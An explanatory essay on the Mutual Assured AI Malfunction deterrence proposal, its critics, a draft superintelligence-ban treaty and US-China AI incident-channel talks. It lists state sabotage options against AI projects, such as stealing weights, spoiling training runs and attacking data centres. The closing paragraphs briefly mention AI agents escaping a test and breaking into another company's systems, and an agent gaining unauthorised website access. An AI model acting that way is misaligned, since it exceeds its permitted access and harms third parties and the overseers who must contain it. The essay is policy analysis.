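*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal to apply deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would retaliate.

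The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state builds it, rivals are at that state's mercy if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to intervene in either case, and a state that expects them to succeed has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

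They set out a ladder of possible responses:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
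| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A state could try to protect its project by burying the data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to agree not to fortify data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They say they are describing a situation and not advocating attacks, although they advise states to expand their arsenals of cyberattacks against AI projects.

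The comparison with nuclear weapons is looser than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. If a first strike costs I to launch, succeeds with probability π, and brings destruction D if it fails, it is worthwhile only if the prize V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I = 1 and D = 100, which are also invented values, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If the chance is only 10 percent, because the victim can probably retaliate, the prize must exceed 910. In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the model assumes that the loser cannot strike back because the winner dominates it in every field, so retaliation is no longer a deterrent.

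In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the idea, accept the difference but reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the project succeeds. That answers the objection, but it requires rivals to notice the project in time.

### Can a rival see the line being crossed?

Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms, so a government that watches only a rival's chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less infrastructure than they expected. Such a government could also attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Closer spying would help, but the rival could not easily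 tell whether a spy was checking its progress or stealing its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would bring these dangers, whether or not states adopted MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, calls this circular, because a state that needs inspections to find out whether a rival has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to act when the rival crosses it. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would be more dangerous.

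Where to draw the line is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at fully automated AI research, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI considers this very late, since some people think the last stage could be too fast for anyone to respond to. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is an example, since no single day marked the change.

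Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line can be useful without being precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. Laws also rely on words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a term like "artificial general intelligence" would be too empty to deter anyone, but they think that continuing talks, and if necessary some early sabotage, could make a vague line clearer.

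These comparisons are not very reassuring. Rivals may have left the American power grid alone for other reasons. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court later decides what it meant, and the United States and China share no such court. In the numerical example, a vague line worked better than a clear one only if punishment was very likely, and that is far from established for AI sabotage.

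*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, found researchers divided over red lines for automated research. One former researcher at a frontier developer described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". But even supporters worried that defining a line more exactly, for example by a test score, would make it correspond less to the danger.

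### Would sabotage work, and would states risk it?

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a team that discovers sabotage can resume training from an earlier copy. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that informed MIRI's critique, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. The sample of games is small, but nobody has better evidence about sabotage on this scale.

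If sabotage only sets a rival back, it may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). A state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the earlier example, suppose sabotage returns the rival to 0.6, where the clear line would have stopped it. If the sabotage fails half the time, going ahead is worth 0.8 on average and stopping is worth 0.6. To deter the rival, the other state would have to do further damage, perhaps to targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI describes this as a shift from denial (making the project fail) to punishment (doing harm that outweighs the project's benefits), which carries a greater risk of war.

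Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and may push it towards safer research methods. If the rival fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, others learn that its intentions are hostile. These benefits are smaller than the stalemate Hendrycks and colleagues described, because the rival continues its project.

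The attacker also has to consider how the victim might respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear strike. At this point the ladder depends on Schelling's logic, since a state that shuts down a rival's power plant makes war more likely without choosing it.

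Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might do so again if it could plainly see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Patell and Guest likewise think that a state might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its sovereignty. These arguments suggest that the threat becomes more credible as the race goes on, while sabotage becomes riskier and the time left to act shrinks.

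Researchers at RAND have proposed other ways to prevent conflict. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that an attacker would gain less. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, that data centres stay vulnerable. Resilience makes a project harder to sabotage, whether the reasons for doing so are good or bad. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which would address the fear that stopping would not make a state safer.

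### Limits that states agree on

States could instead agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. It urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, but left them to decide what the limits should be.

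A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Nobody has settled how to measure such a consensus.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how such a ban might work. They belong to the same institute that published the critique of MAIM, and their draft uses limits that inspectors could check more easily than progress in automated research:

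| What the agreement would cover | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Groups of more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned |

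The agreement would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, although people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition and start as the only members of its executive council. Intelligence agencies would help to find chips, and inspectors would check how the chips were being used.

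The draft's limit on computing power would be among the most precise stopping conditions anyone has proposed, and developers would not judge their own compliance. But the limit weakens as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The draft therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might last for decades, prevent valuable uses of AI and end the American lead. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

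Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break treaties restricting AI unless they are backed by the threat of force. Some supporters of a ban would also accept force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that countries in an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Agreed limits would make such a threat more credible, since every state would know the limits and inspectors could establish who had broken them.

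Whether states would join a moratorium on AI development depends on what they expect to gain by winning the race alone, as it does for two companies deciding whether to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice for superpowers and finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. It says the room for one is currently limited, but points to signs of change.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

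In April 2025, MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Reports of the two governments' talks in September 2026 mention no such threats. American limits on chip sales are meant to hold China back, but they are not the kind of deterrent Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the US government has not named a level of AI that China could stay below to have them eased. Either state could be sabotaging the other in secret, but sabotage does little to deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

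The two governments have instead agreed to warn each other about accidents. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They did not discuss chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments said they would set up a channel for reporting incidents. They planned further talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

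Neither the US nor China explained what would count as an incident, how their planned AI incident channel would work or which agency would run it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

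The rivalry continued around the talks. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of copying the abilities of American models, and that China called the accusation groundless. China has also objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. After the summit, Trump said the United States was too far ahead to want to share its advances.

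The proposed hotline between the US and China would not oblige anyone to halt anything after an incident, but it could prevent one of the mistakes that make sabotage dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that a government might use it to explain an action by an autonomous system that the other could mistake for an attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese data centre, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage might look like covert sabotage. The US government could call to say that it was an accident, but the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe it.
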